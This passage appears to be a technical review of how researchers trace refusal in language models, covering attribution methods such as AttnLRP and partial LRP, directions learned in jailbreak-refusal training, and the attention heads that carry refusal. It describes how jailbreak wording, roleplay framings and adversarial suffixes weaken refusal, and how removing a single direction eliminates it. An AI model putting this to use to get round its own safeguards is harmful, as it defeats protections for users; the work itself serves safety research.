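The weights' share must then pass through the softmax, the function that produces them. For each token, the model computes a raw number, the attention logit *zᵢ*, by taking the dot product of a query vector from the reading position and a key vector from the token. The softmax turns these logits into the weights *aᵢ* by the same calculation as in an attention probe. AttnLRP replaces the softmax with its local slope, which gives

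*R*(*zᵢ*) = *zᵢ* × (*R*(*aᵢ*) − *aᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *R*(*aⱼ*))

If the attention logits are 2.00, 1.49 and 1.08, the weights are about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The logit for "Imagine" gets 2.00 × (0.05 − 0.5 × 0.45) = −0.35. The result is negative because "Imagine" has half of the attention but only a ninth of the relevance. The same calculation gives 0.25 for "hack" and 0.01 for "bank".

The logit is itself a product of query and key, so half of each amount goes to the token's key. Adding the halves from the value vectors gives the three tokens scores of −0.125, 0.423 and 0.105. The score for "Imagine" is now negative, as in leave-one-out. The last position, which supplied the query, gets −0.047.

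These numbers add up to about 0.36, and the other 0.54 of the 0.90 is lost in the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues consider this loss appropriate because a softmax gives nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero, as if it had a bias. Earlier rules that forced the softmax to conserve relevance could produce unstable numbers.

The negative sign for "Imagine" depends partly on an arbitrary constant in how the model represents attention. Subtracting 3 from all three attention logits would leave the attention weights and the head's output unchanged, because a softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But the logit for "Imagine" would become −1.00, its relevance would change from −0.35 to 0.175, and its final total would be positive, at 0.138. So although AttnLRP can detect that a token draws attention away, a change in this constant alone can make it miss the effect.

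You et al. proved that the rule for products has a related problem: the relevances can depend on the order of multiplication. Suppose *y* = *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that *y* = 24. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, equal splitting gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the relevances are 12, 6 and 6. The output is the same in both cases, and so is the effect of setting any one input to zero. For comparison, gradient × input gives each number 24, which adds up to 72, while integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives each number 8.

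They also expect errors where attention is nearly uniform. If all the logits are large but similar, each token may matter a lot, yet the local slope hardly differs between them. In their tests on a small text classifier, the simpler fixed-weight method agreed better with leave-one-out overall, despite its failure in the three-token example.

*Revisiting LRP* identifies another omission in existing LRP rules for transformers. Models encode each token's position as well as its identity, but these rules pass no relevance to the positional part, which breaks conservation. Some of a direction's score could depend on where a phrase occurs, for instance at the end of the prompt, and a map that assigns relevance only to words would leave out that contribution.

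### Normalisation, cost and software

Before each attention or MLP component reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector to a roughly constant size. Doubling every entry of the input doesn't change the output, so the output's slope along the input vector is nearly zero. If LRP used this slope, as AttnLRP does for the softmax, more than 99 per cent of the relevance would disappear at every normalisation. Achtibat and colleagues instead treat the divisor as a constant and pass the relevance through unchanged. They show that the same rule follows from approximating the normalisation around zero rather than around the actual input.

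Holding the divisor fixed creates a blind spot like the one for attention. Suppose a vector extends 3 units along *v* and 4 units at right angles to it, so its length is 5. After rescaling to length 1, its score on *v* is 0.6. Without the 4 units, the score would have been 1.0. A token that supplied only the 4 units therefore lowered the score by 0.4, but LRP assigns it zero relevance.

These shortcuts make LRP simple to program. Arras and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient × input gives the same relevances if the software treats certain quantities as constants. For the version with fixed attention, the constants are the attention weights, the normalisation divisors, and the ratio of output to input at each simple function in the MLPs. For AttnLRP, the software instead halves the gradient at each product and leaves the softmax unchanged. Their implementation ran AttnLRP about 1.5 times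 as fast as the original software on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and almost twice as fast on BERT, a smaller model.

| Method | Cost for *n* tokens and one direction | What the attributions add up to | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | *n* + 1 forward passes | No fixed total | The shortened prompt is a fair comparison |
| Gradient × input | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | No fixed total | The slope at the prompt holds all the way to zero |
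| Integrated gradients | Typically 20 to 300 of each | Score minus baseline score | The baseline represents missing text |
| LRP with fixed attention | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Score minus losses to biases and ε | Attention and normalisation would not have changed |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Score minus losses to biases, ε and the softmax | Equal splits and local slopes describe attention well |

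The original AttnLRP software needs a specially adapted copy of each model. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, avoid this by defining rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, from which they can assemble LRP for most architectures. The details of these rules matter for safety directions. For example, one simple rule they describe for addition splits relevance in proportion to each part's absolute size. If a score of 2 is the sum of 3 and −1, that rule gives the two parts 1.5 and 0.5, whereas the epsilon rule gives them 3 and −1. Both results add up to 2, but only the epsilon rule shows that the second part lowered the score.

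Because relevances are additive, researchers can also sum them over groups of tokens. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) used AttnLRP to compare the total relevance of image or audio tokens with that of text tokens. For a jailbreak that places a harmful request inside a story, one could compare the total relevance of the request's tokens with that of the story's tokens.

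### Partial LRP

LRP can start from any single number. Achtibat and colleagues used it on individual MLP neurons. They collected the prompts that activated a neuron most, then traced the activation back to words. In the small model Phi-1.5, they traced one neuron to words about cold. Unlike a neuron, a direction usually involves every entry of the activation. To trace directions, Pan and colleagues developed partial LRP (PLRP), which they used on the directions that safety training had changed in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

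PLRP first projects the activation onto one or more chosen directions and discards everything orthogonal to them. Without this projection, LRP would explain the whole activation, and the tokens that contribute to a small direction would be hard to distinguish from those that contribute to larger ones. Pan and colleagues used activations from the position of the first generated token.

The starting relevance is the squared length of the projection. For perpendicular directions *v*₁ to *vₖ*, it is

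*P* = (*v*₁·*h*)² + … + (*vₖ*·*h*)²

With a single direction, this is *s*². The epsilon rule then divides *P* among the entries of the activation, and the AttnLRP rules carry it back through the layers to the token embeddings. An embedding has thousands of entries, each with its own relevance, so the last step adds up the relevance values to give one number per token. Repeating the process over many training prompts and listing the tokens with the most relevance gives the direction's trigger tokens. For some directions, these were words like "hypothetical" and "fictional".

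Squaring changes what the signs mean. In the three-token example with fixed attention, *s* = 0.90 and so *P* = 0.81. The epsilon rule gives each token its share of the score multiplied by 0.81. For "hack", that is 0.60/0.90 × 0.81 = 0.54. "Imagine" gets 0.09 and "bank" gets 0.18. In general, a token that contributes *cᵢ* to the score gets a relevance of

*Rᵢ* = (*cᵢ*/*s*) × *s*² = *cᵢ* × *s*

The method multiplies each contribution by the total score. If the three contributions were instead −0.10, −0.60 and −0.20, the score would be −0.90, and multiplying them by it would give 0.09, 0.54 and 0.18 again. The two maps would be identical even though the scores have opposite signs.

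In PLRP, a token therefore has positive relevance if it pushed the score away from zero, whether the score is positive or negative, and negative relevance if it pulled the score towards zero. If a score of −0.90 is the sum of −1.20 from one token and 0.30 from another, their relevances are 1.08 and −0.27. A reader who took positive relevance to mean "raises the score" would get both tokens the wrong way round.

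This property is useful here because the decomposition that produced these directions determines each one only up to sign. *v* and −*v* are equally valid, and which one the software returns is arbitrary. Squaring ensures that both give the same map. Dividing a token's relevance by *s* recovers its signed contribution.

Finding which end of a direction goes with refusal requires comparing scores with the model's behaviour, because the sign of *s* alone doesn't show it. In Pan and colleagues' fine-tuned model, refusals became less common as the score on the largest direction increased, so a word that raised this score worked against refusal.

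Another problem is that PLRP measures scores from zero, which may not be neutral. Suppose harmless prompts score about 5 on a direction and harmful ones about 8. PLRP traces the full 8, so much of the relevance could go to words that harmless prompts also contain. A developer wants to know where the extra 3 came from. One could instead measure the score from the harmless average before tracing it, or compare the maps of two matched prompts.

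When PLRP uses several directions together, it multiplies each token's contribution to each direction by the prompt's score on that direction, then adds the products. Suppose a prompt scores 0.90 on one direction and −2.00 on a second, and "Imagine" contributes 0.10 to the first and −0.50 to the second. The token's relevance is 0.10 × 0.90 + (−0.50) × (−2.00) = 1.09, almost all of it from the second direction. A relevance map for a group of directions therefore mostly shows which tokens activate the directions with the largest scores in absolute value. For the same reason, prompts with large scores dominate averages over a dataset unless the researcher rescales each map first.

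### Tracing a direction to earlier directions

Pan and colleagues also stopped the backward pass at an earlier layer, before it reached the tokens, to find which directions in that layer contributed to a direction in a later one. The relevance at the earlier layer is spread over the thousands of entries of an activation, so it then has to be expressed in terms of directions.

To do this, they write the earlier activation as a weighted sum of the *k* largest directions found at that layer, plus a remainder:

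*h* = *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *wₖvₖ* + remainder

The weights make the remainder as small as possible. Since the *k* directions are perpendicular, each weight is the activation's score on its direction. The sum is a linear layer with the weights as its inputs, so the epsilon rule can pass the relevance one step further back, to the weights and the remainder. The researchers then drop the remainder's share, rescale the other shares to make up for it, and average each one over all training samples.

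Suppose a later direction has a squared score of 0.81, and tracing it back to layer 14 gives 0.48 to the first direction, 0.12 to the second and 0.21 to the remainder. Leaving out the remainder and rescaling the first two to sum to 1 gives them shares of 0.8 and 0.2. A negative share would mean that the earlier direction's part of the activation pulled the later score towards zero.

The result is a set of links between directions in different layers. Pan and colleagues used these links to follow how a direction that predicts refusal develops from layer to layer, and found that in most layers it drew mainly on its counterpart in the layer before. The rescaling is a reason for caution about the size of these shares, because it leaves out the relevance that passed through parts of the activation outside the chosen directions. In the example, that was about a quarter of the relevance, but the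 final shares would still be 0.8 and 0.2 if it had been nine tenths.

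## Which directions respond to jailbreak phrasing rather than to harm?

Pan and colleagues (ICML 2025) developed partial LRP to answer this question for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained the model to recognise jailbreaks, then examined the directions that the training had changed. In the middle layers, the largest of these directions responded mainly to the topic of a request. Some smaller ones responded to its phrasing, such as a hypothetical setting, a mention of ChatGPT, or a demand that the answer open cheerfully. The evidence for these labels is much stronger for some directions than for others.

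### What the training changed

The training set had 1,300 harmful prompts and 1,300 harmless ones. The harmful prompts included both plain requests and requests that the researchers had altered using various jailbreak methods. Most of the underlying requests came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. The harmless prompts came from OR-Bench, a collection of acceptable requests that look risky.

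Pan and colleagues trained two versions of the model, each for one pass through the data. The supervised version learned a fixed target output for each prompt. The other used direct preference optimisation (DPO), learning from pairs of answers in which the better one was a refusal if the prompt was harmful and a helpful reply if it was harmless. Across the jailbreaks, the average StrongREJECT score, which measures how harmful a model's answers are, fell from 0.65 to 0.05, and the model's accuracy in deciding when to refuse reached 90 per cent.

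The researchers then decomposed *W* − *I*, the fitted change in activations apart from the constant offset, into a sum of terms. Each has a strength σ, a direction *v* that the term reads, and a direction *u* that it writes to:

(*W* − *I*)*x* = σ₁(*v*₁·*x*)*u*₁ + σ₂(*v*₂·*x*)*u*₂ + …

Suppose σ₁ = 2, *v*₁ = (1, 0, 0) and *u*₁ = (0, 1, 0), and ignore the other terms and the offset. An activation of (3, 1, 5) scores 3 on *v*₁, so training moves it 2 × 3 = 6 units along *u*₁, to (3, 7, 5).

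The components Pan and colleagues study are the *v*s, or right singular vectors. A prompt's score on a component therefore measures how strongly the prompt triggers a learned change, which may itself lie along a different direction. They label components by layer and rank, so L14-C2 is the second-largest component at layer 14.

To count the components that matter at a layer, they use the effective rank. This is the smallest number *k* of components whose squared strengths make up a chosen share τ of the total:

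(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ

If the strengths are 6, 3, 2 and 1, their squares are 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. The effective rank is then 1 for a share of 70 per cent, 2 for 90 per cent and 3 for 95 per cent.

In the supervised version, the effective rank stayed at 1 through the first ten layers at every threshold Pan and colleagues tried. They take this to mean that training neither added nor strengthened directions in those layers. The rank then peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer, whereas in the DPO version it kept rising.

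The ranking of components is less reliable than it appears from these figures. A component's squared strength equals its share of the actual change only if activations vary equally along every component. A component with a large σ contributes little if prompts hardly differ along it. The fit may not be unique either. Each row of *W* has 4,096 unknown weights, one for each entry in an activation. If the fit used one activation for each of the 2,600 training prompts, many different matrices would match the data perfectly, and the components would depend on which one the software returned.

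### The largest component and refusal

Pan and colleagues used each layer's largest component as a linear classifier to predict whether the model would refuse. In the later layers, both this component and a refusal direction of the kind Arditi and colleagues introduced were highly accurate. In the early layers the refusal direction did better, possibly because it picks up early signs of harmfulness.

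The best of the first 100 components at each layer came closer to the refusal direction's accuracy, even though all 100 were almost perpendicular to that direction. The researchers infer that the refusal direction combines several safety features. Picking the best of 100 inflates accuracy, but picking the same way from components of the activations themselves, instead of components of the change in activations from training, did not produce a good predictor. The predictive directions therefore seem to come from that change.

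Accuracy levelled off at about layer 15 of 32. The log-likelihood of the predictions kept rising after that, so the later layers made the classifier more confident but not more accurate. Layer 14 is therefore a sensible place to look for the features that determine whether the model refuses.

Removing the largest component at layer 25, L25-C1, eliminated the fine-tuned model's ability to refuse. A single direction can therefore control refusal even when several earlier ones feed into it. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) also reports that removing one direction was enough to suppress refusals that came from safety training. Different extraction methods found different directions that worked about equally well. Refusals in more general contexts were harder to control, even with five directions.

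### Four directions at layer 14

To find out what the components respond to, Pan and colleagues traced them to the tokens of a prompt they wrote by hand. In it, they cast the model as a version of ChatGPT that ignores its safety policy, ask for a fictional study of how online communities promote divisive ideologies, and tell the model to start with a cheerful offer of help.

| Component | Tokens with the most relevance | Suggested meaning | Relevance to L25-C1 |
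|---|---|---|---|
| L14-C1 | "divisive", "ideologies", "PT", "not" | Harmful subject matter | 0.517 |
| L14-C2 | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | Hypothetical framing | −0.108 |
| L14-C5 | "Chat", "G", "PT" | The name ChatGPT | 0.094 |
| L14-C6 | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | A demanded cheerful opening in an imagined setting | 0.086 |

The last column gives each component's share of the relevance of L25-C1, the component that controls refusal, averaged over the training prompts.

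The differences between the token lists are a good reason to trace components separately. When the researchers applied ordinary LRP to the whole activation at layer 14, the top tokens were "hypothetical", "divisive", "Imagine" and "promotes", a mixture of framing and subject matter. Partial LRP mostly separates the two. But the list for L14-C1 also contains "not" and "PT", the last piece of "ChatGPT", which aren't harmful subject matter. "PT" appears again in the list for L15-C1, the largest component one layer later.

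Pan and colleagues describe the listed tokens as the most relevant ones in the training data, but every token in the table occurs in the handcrafted prompt. One prompt isn't enough to tell whether L14-C1 responds to harm or to the topic of the request. Replacing "divisive ideologies" with "garden birds" and keeping the rest of the prompt the same would be a simple test. If the labels are right, the score on L14-C1 should move towards its value for harmless prompts, while those on the other three components should barely change.

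Pan and colleagues make a stronger claim in their label for L14-C6, which says that this component activates when the cheerful opening and "Imagine" occur together. A heatmap can't establish that, because it divides one score among the tokens present and could look the same if each phrase activated the component by itself. Testing the claim requires versions of the prompt with only one of the two phrases.

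Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) used this kind of design in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, but measured the model's responses rather than its score on L14-C6. They divided the text around a request into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, then tested all eight combinations. A part with little effect by itself could have a larger effect when other parts were present, so it is plausible that a model responds to a combination of phrases, as the label for L14-C6 implies.

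The signs in the last column don't show on their own whether a direction makes refusal more or less likely. In partial LRP, a negative share for L14-C2 means only that it pulled the score on L25-C1 towards zero. If harmful prompts score on the refusing side of zero, this would weaken refusal. For a harmless prompt on the other side, it would move the model closer to refusing. Pan and colleagues take the −0.108 for L14-C2 to mean that hypothetical framing makes refusal less likely, but that figure is an average over both kinds of prompt.

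The same problem affects the positive shares of L14-C5 and L14-C6. The sizes are easier to compare, and L14-C1 has roughly five or six times as much relevance as any of the three wording components. So even in a model trained on jailbreaks, most of the traced relevance passes through the component that Pan and colleagues associate with subject matter.

### Removing the cheerful-opening direction

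Pan and colleagues noticed that the tokens for L14-C6 match the typical wording of PAIR, an automated jailbreak method whose prompts often combine an imagined scenario with a demand that the answer open positively. When they removed L14-C6 from the supervised model's activations during generation, the model stopped refusing PAIR prompts but still refused the other jailbreaks.

The study's best evidence that a direction responds to jailbreak wording comes from removing L14-C6. The removal affected the jailbreak that the direction's token list had suggested it would. This result also shows that the model uses L14-C6.

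However, PAIR was also the hardest of the established jailbreak methods for the model to learn to refuse. After training with ten examples of each method, 75 per cent of PAIR prompts still succeeded, compared with at most 12 per cent for the other established methods compared. With 80 examples, the figures were 12 per cent for PAIR and at most 3 per cent for the others. If PAIR refusals were the most fragile, a disturbance unrelated to cheerful openings might have broken them first. Removing L14-C2 or L14-C5 instead, or a random direction that accounts for as much of the activation, would help distinguish these explanations.

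The side effects also raise doubts about how specific L14-C6 is. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Pan and colleagues measured it on the answers in Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 7.10 |
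| Supervised version | 6.59 |
| Supervised version without L25-C1 | 7.04 |
| Supervised version without L14-C6 | 7.32 |

Removing L14-C6 raised perplexity by 11 per cent, from 6.59 to 7.32. Removing L25-C1 did less damage, even though doing so eliminated refusal entirely. Part of the difference may be due to depth, since a change at layer 14 affects more later layers. But L14-C6 evidently carries information that the model also uses for ordinary text. Polite openings are common in helpful answers, so a direction for "happy to help" could easily have uses unrelated to jailbreaks.

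In another experiment, the researchers removed most of the smaller components together but left the largest one and any that closely tracked harmfulness. The model then refused harmful prompts less often, which supports the claim that features other than harmfulness contribute to refusal.

The scores on the largest component make this result harder to interpret. Removing the smaller components moved harmful prompts' scores further from those of harmless prompts, which should have made refusal more likely if the model simply refused prompts that scored on the harmful side. Removing so many directions at once may have put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces, where the score no longer predicts refusal as usual.

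### Why a wording detector can support refusal

Jailbreak wording makes an ordinary chat model less likely to refuse, but a direction for such wording helps the fine-tuned model refuse. The training data probably explains this difference. The researchers applied jailbreak methods only to harmful prompts, and the harmless half of the data consisted of unmodified OR-Bench requests. The model could therefore learn to refuse the jailbreak prompts by recognising their wording.

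Suppose 600 of the 1,300 harmful prompts demand a cheerful opening and none of the harmless ones do. Every prompt with that demand is then harmful, so training will reward any link between the demand and refusal. If 600 harmless prompts also contained the demand, half of the prompts with it would be harmful, the same share as in the whole dataset. The demand would then not help the model tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the model would have to rely on the request itself.

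Wording may be an especially useful cue because jailbreaks weaken the signal from harm. Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same topic and form, then measured the average difference between their activations. They compared this difference with and without a roleplay prompt around the request. For example, if the difference along a direction is 10 units without the roleplay and 4 with it, the ratio is 0.4.

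When roleplay overturned a refusal, the model still distinguished strongly between harmful and harmless requests at the tokens of the request. The distinction was weaker at the template tokens just before the answer, and it was weaker there for requests that the model answered than for those it continued to refuse. After training, a direction that detects roleplay wording could make up for this loss.

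*JBShield* (2025), a defence against jailbreaks, defines one direction by the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and another by the difference between jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts. In Mistral 7B, the logit lens gives "caution" and "warning" for the harm direction, even when the direction is computed with PAIR jailbreaks instead of plain harmful prompts. For the jailbreak direction, it gives "yes" and "sure" with PAIR prompts, and "character", "persona" and "imagined" with a family of roleplay jailbreaks.

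These are output words rather than input triggers, but they suggest that the jailbreak direction makes the model more likely to comply. The defence therefore subtracts this direction and adds the harm direction, which reduced the average jailbreak success rate from 61 to 2 per cent. In the model that Pan and colleagues trained, removing the direction for similar wording instead made the model comply. The same phrasing can therefore be associated with compliance in one model and with refusal in another that has learned to treat it as a warning sign.

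Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how harmless wording becomes a cue for refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, they used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of harmful training prompts. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one legally and retrieve them.

A version of Llama 3 8B with most of its refusals removed rejected 3.63 per cent of these harmless prompts, but it rejected all of them after fine-tuning on the harmful originals alone. When the training also included ordinary harmless prompts, it still rejected 71 per cent. The rate was lower for looser paraphrases, at 45 per cent for those that shared least with the originals. The model had evidently learned to associate refusal with parts of the prompts that were not harmful.

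The remedy they tested fits this explanation. They replaced about 22,000 general harmless training prompts with 248 based on the edited ones, so that the same cues also appeared in prompts the model should answer. Refusals of school maths problems fell from 96 to 1 per cent. The model also became somewhat easier to attack, and the success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 1 to 8 per cent. These cues were ordinary topics and ways of asking for help rather than jailbreak wording, but the same process could explain L14-C5 and L14-C6.

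A model that relies on such cues may refuse harmless prompts that contain them and answer harmful prompts that lack them. Xue and colleagues demonstrated the first error. Pan and colleagues found that rewording harmful prompts to avoid the attributed tokens made the model refuse less often, which they took as a sign that safety training had taught it spurious correlations. They used harmless test prompts from OR-Bench without altering them, so their tests would not reveal whether the model also refuses harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

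### Do the labels hold beyond this experiment?

Pan and colleagues write in the main text that they trained the supervised version to produce refusals, but in the appendix they describe training it to label prompts as safe or unsafe. They read activations at the first generated token, so the components may reflect the choice of a label rather than the decision to decline a request. This would also explain why the effective rank returns to 1 at the last layer, since a model that only has to choose between two labels may need just one direction there.

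The distinction matters because a classifier can do well by recognising familiar jailbreak templates, while a model that learns to write refusals may develop different components. The two removals described above used the supervised version, so they don't show whether the DPO version has a counterpart to L14-C6.

Pan and colleagues also support their method with a theorem about models whose training has converged, meaning that no available change to the parameters would improve the training objective by more than a small amount. According to the theorem, for every direction that training changed, there are two prompts whose activations differ only along that direction, and the model is more likely to give the desired output for one than for the other. If this is right, each of these directions helps with the training task on some prompts, although it need not correspond to anything a person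 would recognise.

The proof doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that a converged model can't contain a useless direction. They suppose that a model has such a direction and remove it, which leaves the model's outputs, and therefore its training score, unchanged. But a model can have the best possible score and still contain something useless. For example, training might shift activations along a direction that no later layer reads, and removing the shift would leave the score at its maximum. The argument needs an additional reason why training avoids unnecessary changes. The theorem also applies only if the researchers' single epoch of training was enough for the model to converge.

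No direct replication seems to have appeared by December 2026, but other work from that year tests parts of the account. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) applied a similar decomposition to the activations of Gemma 3 1B before and after training it to refuse harmful requests. The largest direction accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how the activations changed at layer 7, but only 20 per cent at layer 22. This resembles the low effective rank that Pan and colleagues found in early layers.

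Chopra's results give less support to the idea that large directions have clear safety meanings. He compared the directions with SAE features, which already had automatically written descriptions. At layer 22, five of the ten features that best matched the largest direction were unrelated to the task, and two concerned safety. At layer 7, 20 features closely matched at least one of the directions he examined, and none concerned safety. The training prompts were plain harmful requests, so the experiment could not have produced directions for jailbreak wording. The experiment does show that training can change a direction strongly without giving it an obvious connection to what the model learned.

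In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations separate wording from content. They built a dataset with the same goals in different framings and the same framings around different goals, then trained a small network to split each activation into a goal part and a framing part. In Llama 3 8B, the goal explained 37 per cent of the variation in the goal part, and the framing explained 18 per cent. In the framing part, the framing explained 22 per cent and the goal 18 per cent.

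The split was only partial, and the framing part reflected the goal nearly as much as the framing. A detector that used only this part and flagged prompts unlike those with harmless framings was 82 per cent accurate on last-layer activations. This suggests that framing can help identify jailbreaks, but some of the accuracy may come from information about the goal, so the result doesn't show that framing alone is enough.

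Evidence about single words is weaker still. Zhang and colleagues chose 24 words that they expected to lower refusal, including some that suggest fiction, and added them one at a time to the end of prompts. No group of words clearly lowered refusal, and words that suggest containment raised it by 7.5 percentage points. The fiction words lowered refusal the most, but only by 3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a 9-point decrease to a 3-point increase. This suggests that "fictional" matters as part of a framing but has little effect by itself. The result is compatible with the token list for L14-C2, since adding a word to the end of a prompt doesn't turn the request into a hypothetical one.

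The components may also be specific to one trained model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how often models answered each prompt in a shared set of jailbreaks, then correlated these rates between models. Copies that shared the same pretraining and differed only in the random seed for safety training had an average correlation of 0.984. With a different pretraining seed, the correlation fell to 0.811, almost as low as the 0.779 for models trained on different data.

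These models had only 150 and 300 million parameters, so the figures may not apply to an eight-billion-parameter Llama. Pan and colleagues trained two other models, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, and found that both became better at refusing jailbreaks. But that comparison looked at the models' responses, and similar improvements could come from different internal cues. Another model that learned to refuse PAIR prompts equally well might not have a component like L14-C6.

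## Which attention heads and MLP layers link the tokens to the refusal direction?

A token attribution doesn't show which parts of the model carried a word's influence to the end of the prompt, where researchers usually measure the refusal score. Attention heads have to move that influence between positions, because an MLP works on one position at a time. The evidence so far suggests that in the middle layers, attention makes the largest single contributions to the refusal direction (the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones). Nearer the output, MLPs do more to make the model favour the opening words of a refusal.

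### Direct feature attribution

Direct feature attribution splits a score on a direction *v* into a sum of contributions from individual components. Each contribution is the dot product of the component's output with *v*. For example, a score of 8 might consist of 1 from the template token's own vector, 4 from one head, −2 from another head and 5 from an MLP.

Researchers can then split a head's share among the tokens it read. The head multiplies the activation *hⱼ* at each position by a fixed matrix *W* and adds up the results, weighted by its attention weights *aⱼ*. Position *j* therefore contributes

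*aⱼ* × (*Whⱼ*)·*v* = *aⱼ* × *hⱼ*·(*W*ᵀ*v*)

where *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped. The vector *W*ᵀ*v* is the direction that the head reads in the tokens, and it can differ completely from *v*. In the toy example with the word "lock", the head turned each unit of the third entry into one unit along *v*, so *W*ᵀ*v* is (0, 0, 1). The activation at "lock", (0, 0, 5), scores 0 on *v* but 5 on this reading direction. With an attention weight of 0.4, the word contributes 2.

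The method credits a component only for what it writes directly along *v*, so it leaves out indirect paths through later layers. If a head in layer 5 writes a vector at right angles to *v*, and this causes an MLP in layer 12 to write 3 units along *v*, the method credits all 3 units to the MLP and none to the head or the tokens it attended to. The formula can't divide the MLP's 3 units among tokens, because the MLP takes input only from its own position and isn't linear. Indirect paths can matter a great deal, as they did for the harm words that Zhang and colleagues tested.

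The split also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it would not show that "Imagine" lowered the score by drawing attention away from "hack". Because *hⱼ* already contains information from earlier words, a large share assigned to a full stop may come from the sentence before it.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) tries to follow some of the indirect paths. The method adds up the reading directions of all the heads in a layer, uses the sum as the target direction for the layer before, and repeats this back to the first layer. The calculation ignores MLPs and normalisation. The published algorithm also omits the path along the residual stream, so it counts an early head's influence only where heads in every layer in between pass it on.

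Normalisation can make even the direct calculation wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that the components' contributions in OLMo-3 7B added up to 3.05 times the correct total. Correcting for the model's normalisation brought the ratio to 0.9999. Llama 3.1 8B needed no correction.

### How a suffix shifted attention

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues used direct feature attribution to study why a jailbreak lowers the refusal score. They took 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B Chat refuses and ran each one by itself, with an adversarial suffix (a string of text that makes the model comply), and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token, activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the plain instructions and for those with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, the activations looked much like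 those on harmless instructions.

The researchers then picked the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on the plain instructions. With the adversarial suffix, these heads contributed much less, and their attention from the last position moved from the instruction to the suffix. The random suffixes show that the longer prompt alone didn't cause this.

In these models, each position can attend only to earlier ones, so a suffix can't change the activations at the instruction that precedes it. Each head could therefore copy the same information from the instruction in all three runs, and any fall in the instruction's share of a head's contribution must come from the attention weights.

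The experiment doesn't show what causes the shift, and Arditi and colleagues caution that it covers only one model and one suffix. They also didn't restore the original attention weights to see whether refusal returned, so the shift might account for only part of the suffix's effect.

Yin and colleagues studied several kinds of jailbreak in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak version, which left 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3 out of about 10,000 attempts. Under jailbreaks, some heads, mostly in early layers, contributed less to the refusal score, while others, in the middle layers, contributed as much or more. The refusal score in the middle layers remained substantial even though the model complied. In Qwen, by contrast, the suffix lowered the score almost to the level for harmless requests.

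In Llama, the jailbreak text also seems to do more than take attention away from the request, because it made negative contributions to the affected heads. Suppressing a few of these heads was enough to stop the model from refusing plain harmful requests. Yin and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean every real jailbreak works the same way.

Attention can also shift without a jailbreak. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu et al., 2025) compared Qwen3-4B with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning off leaves an empty reasoning section in the chat template, and some heads attended strongly to it before the model began its answer. With reasoning on, one of these heads attended to the template word "assistant" instead. The model gave harmful answers to 23 per cent of harmful requests with reasoning on and 15 per cent with it off.

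Removing these heads lowered a refusal probe's readings more than removing random heads did, though the probe gives only indirect evidence about the model's answers. If such a head writes to the refusal direction, dividing its contribution among tokens would credit a template token with no content of its own, and wouldn't show how the request influenced the activations at that token.

### How many components write the direction?

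Eight heads may be a small part of those involved. In OLMo-3 7B, Reblitz-Richardson ranked heads by how specifically they wrote to the part of the activation that carries the refusal decision. The top head accounted for 11.7 per cent of the total, the top ten for 45 per cent and the top 67 for 80 per cent. MLPs supplied 38 per cent of what the model's components wrote at that position, compared with 30 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B.

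In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) studied whole attention layers rather than single heads, in four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters. They looked for a small set of components that was enough to reproduce the effect of removing the refusal direction from the residual stream. Sets containing 28 to 48 per cent of the earlier components reproduced 88 to 101 per cent of the full effect.

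They then projected each selected component's average difference between harmful and harmless prompts onto the refusal direction. The largest contributions came from attention layers in all four models, while MLP contributions were smaller and more spread out. In Qwen3-4B and Mistral Small 3.2, one early attention layer contributed more than many layers closer to where the researchers read the direction. The selected components together supplied only 50 to 63 per cent of the direction, and the rest came from many small contributions that the selection had dropped.

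Direct contributions can be misleading about which components to include in an intervention. In Qwen3-4B, the MLPs in layers 12 and 14 wrote against the refusal direction on average, yet leaving them out of the intervention lowered its success rate by about 0.1. This is probably because an MLP's output changes when earlier components change, whereas direct feature attribution measures that output only in the normal run.

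### From attention to MLPs

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) separated two jobs a component might do: carrying information about harm and making the model favour refusal. They compared 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

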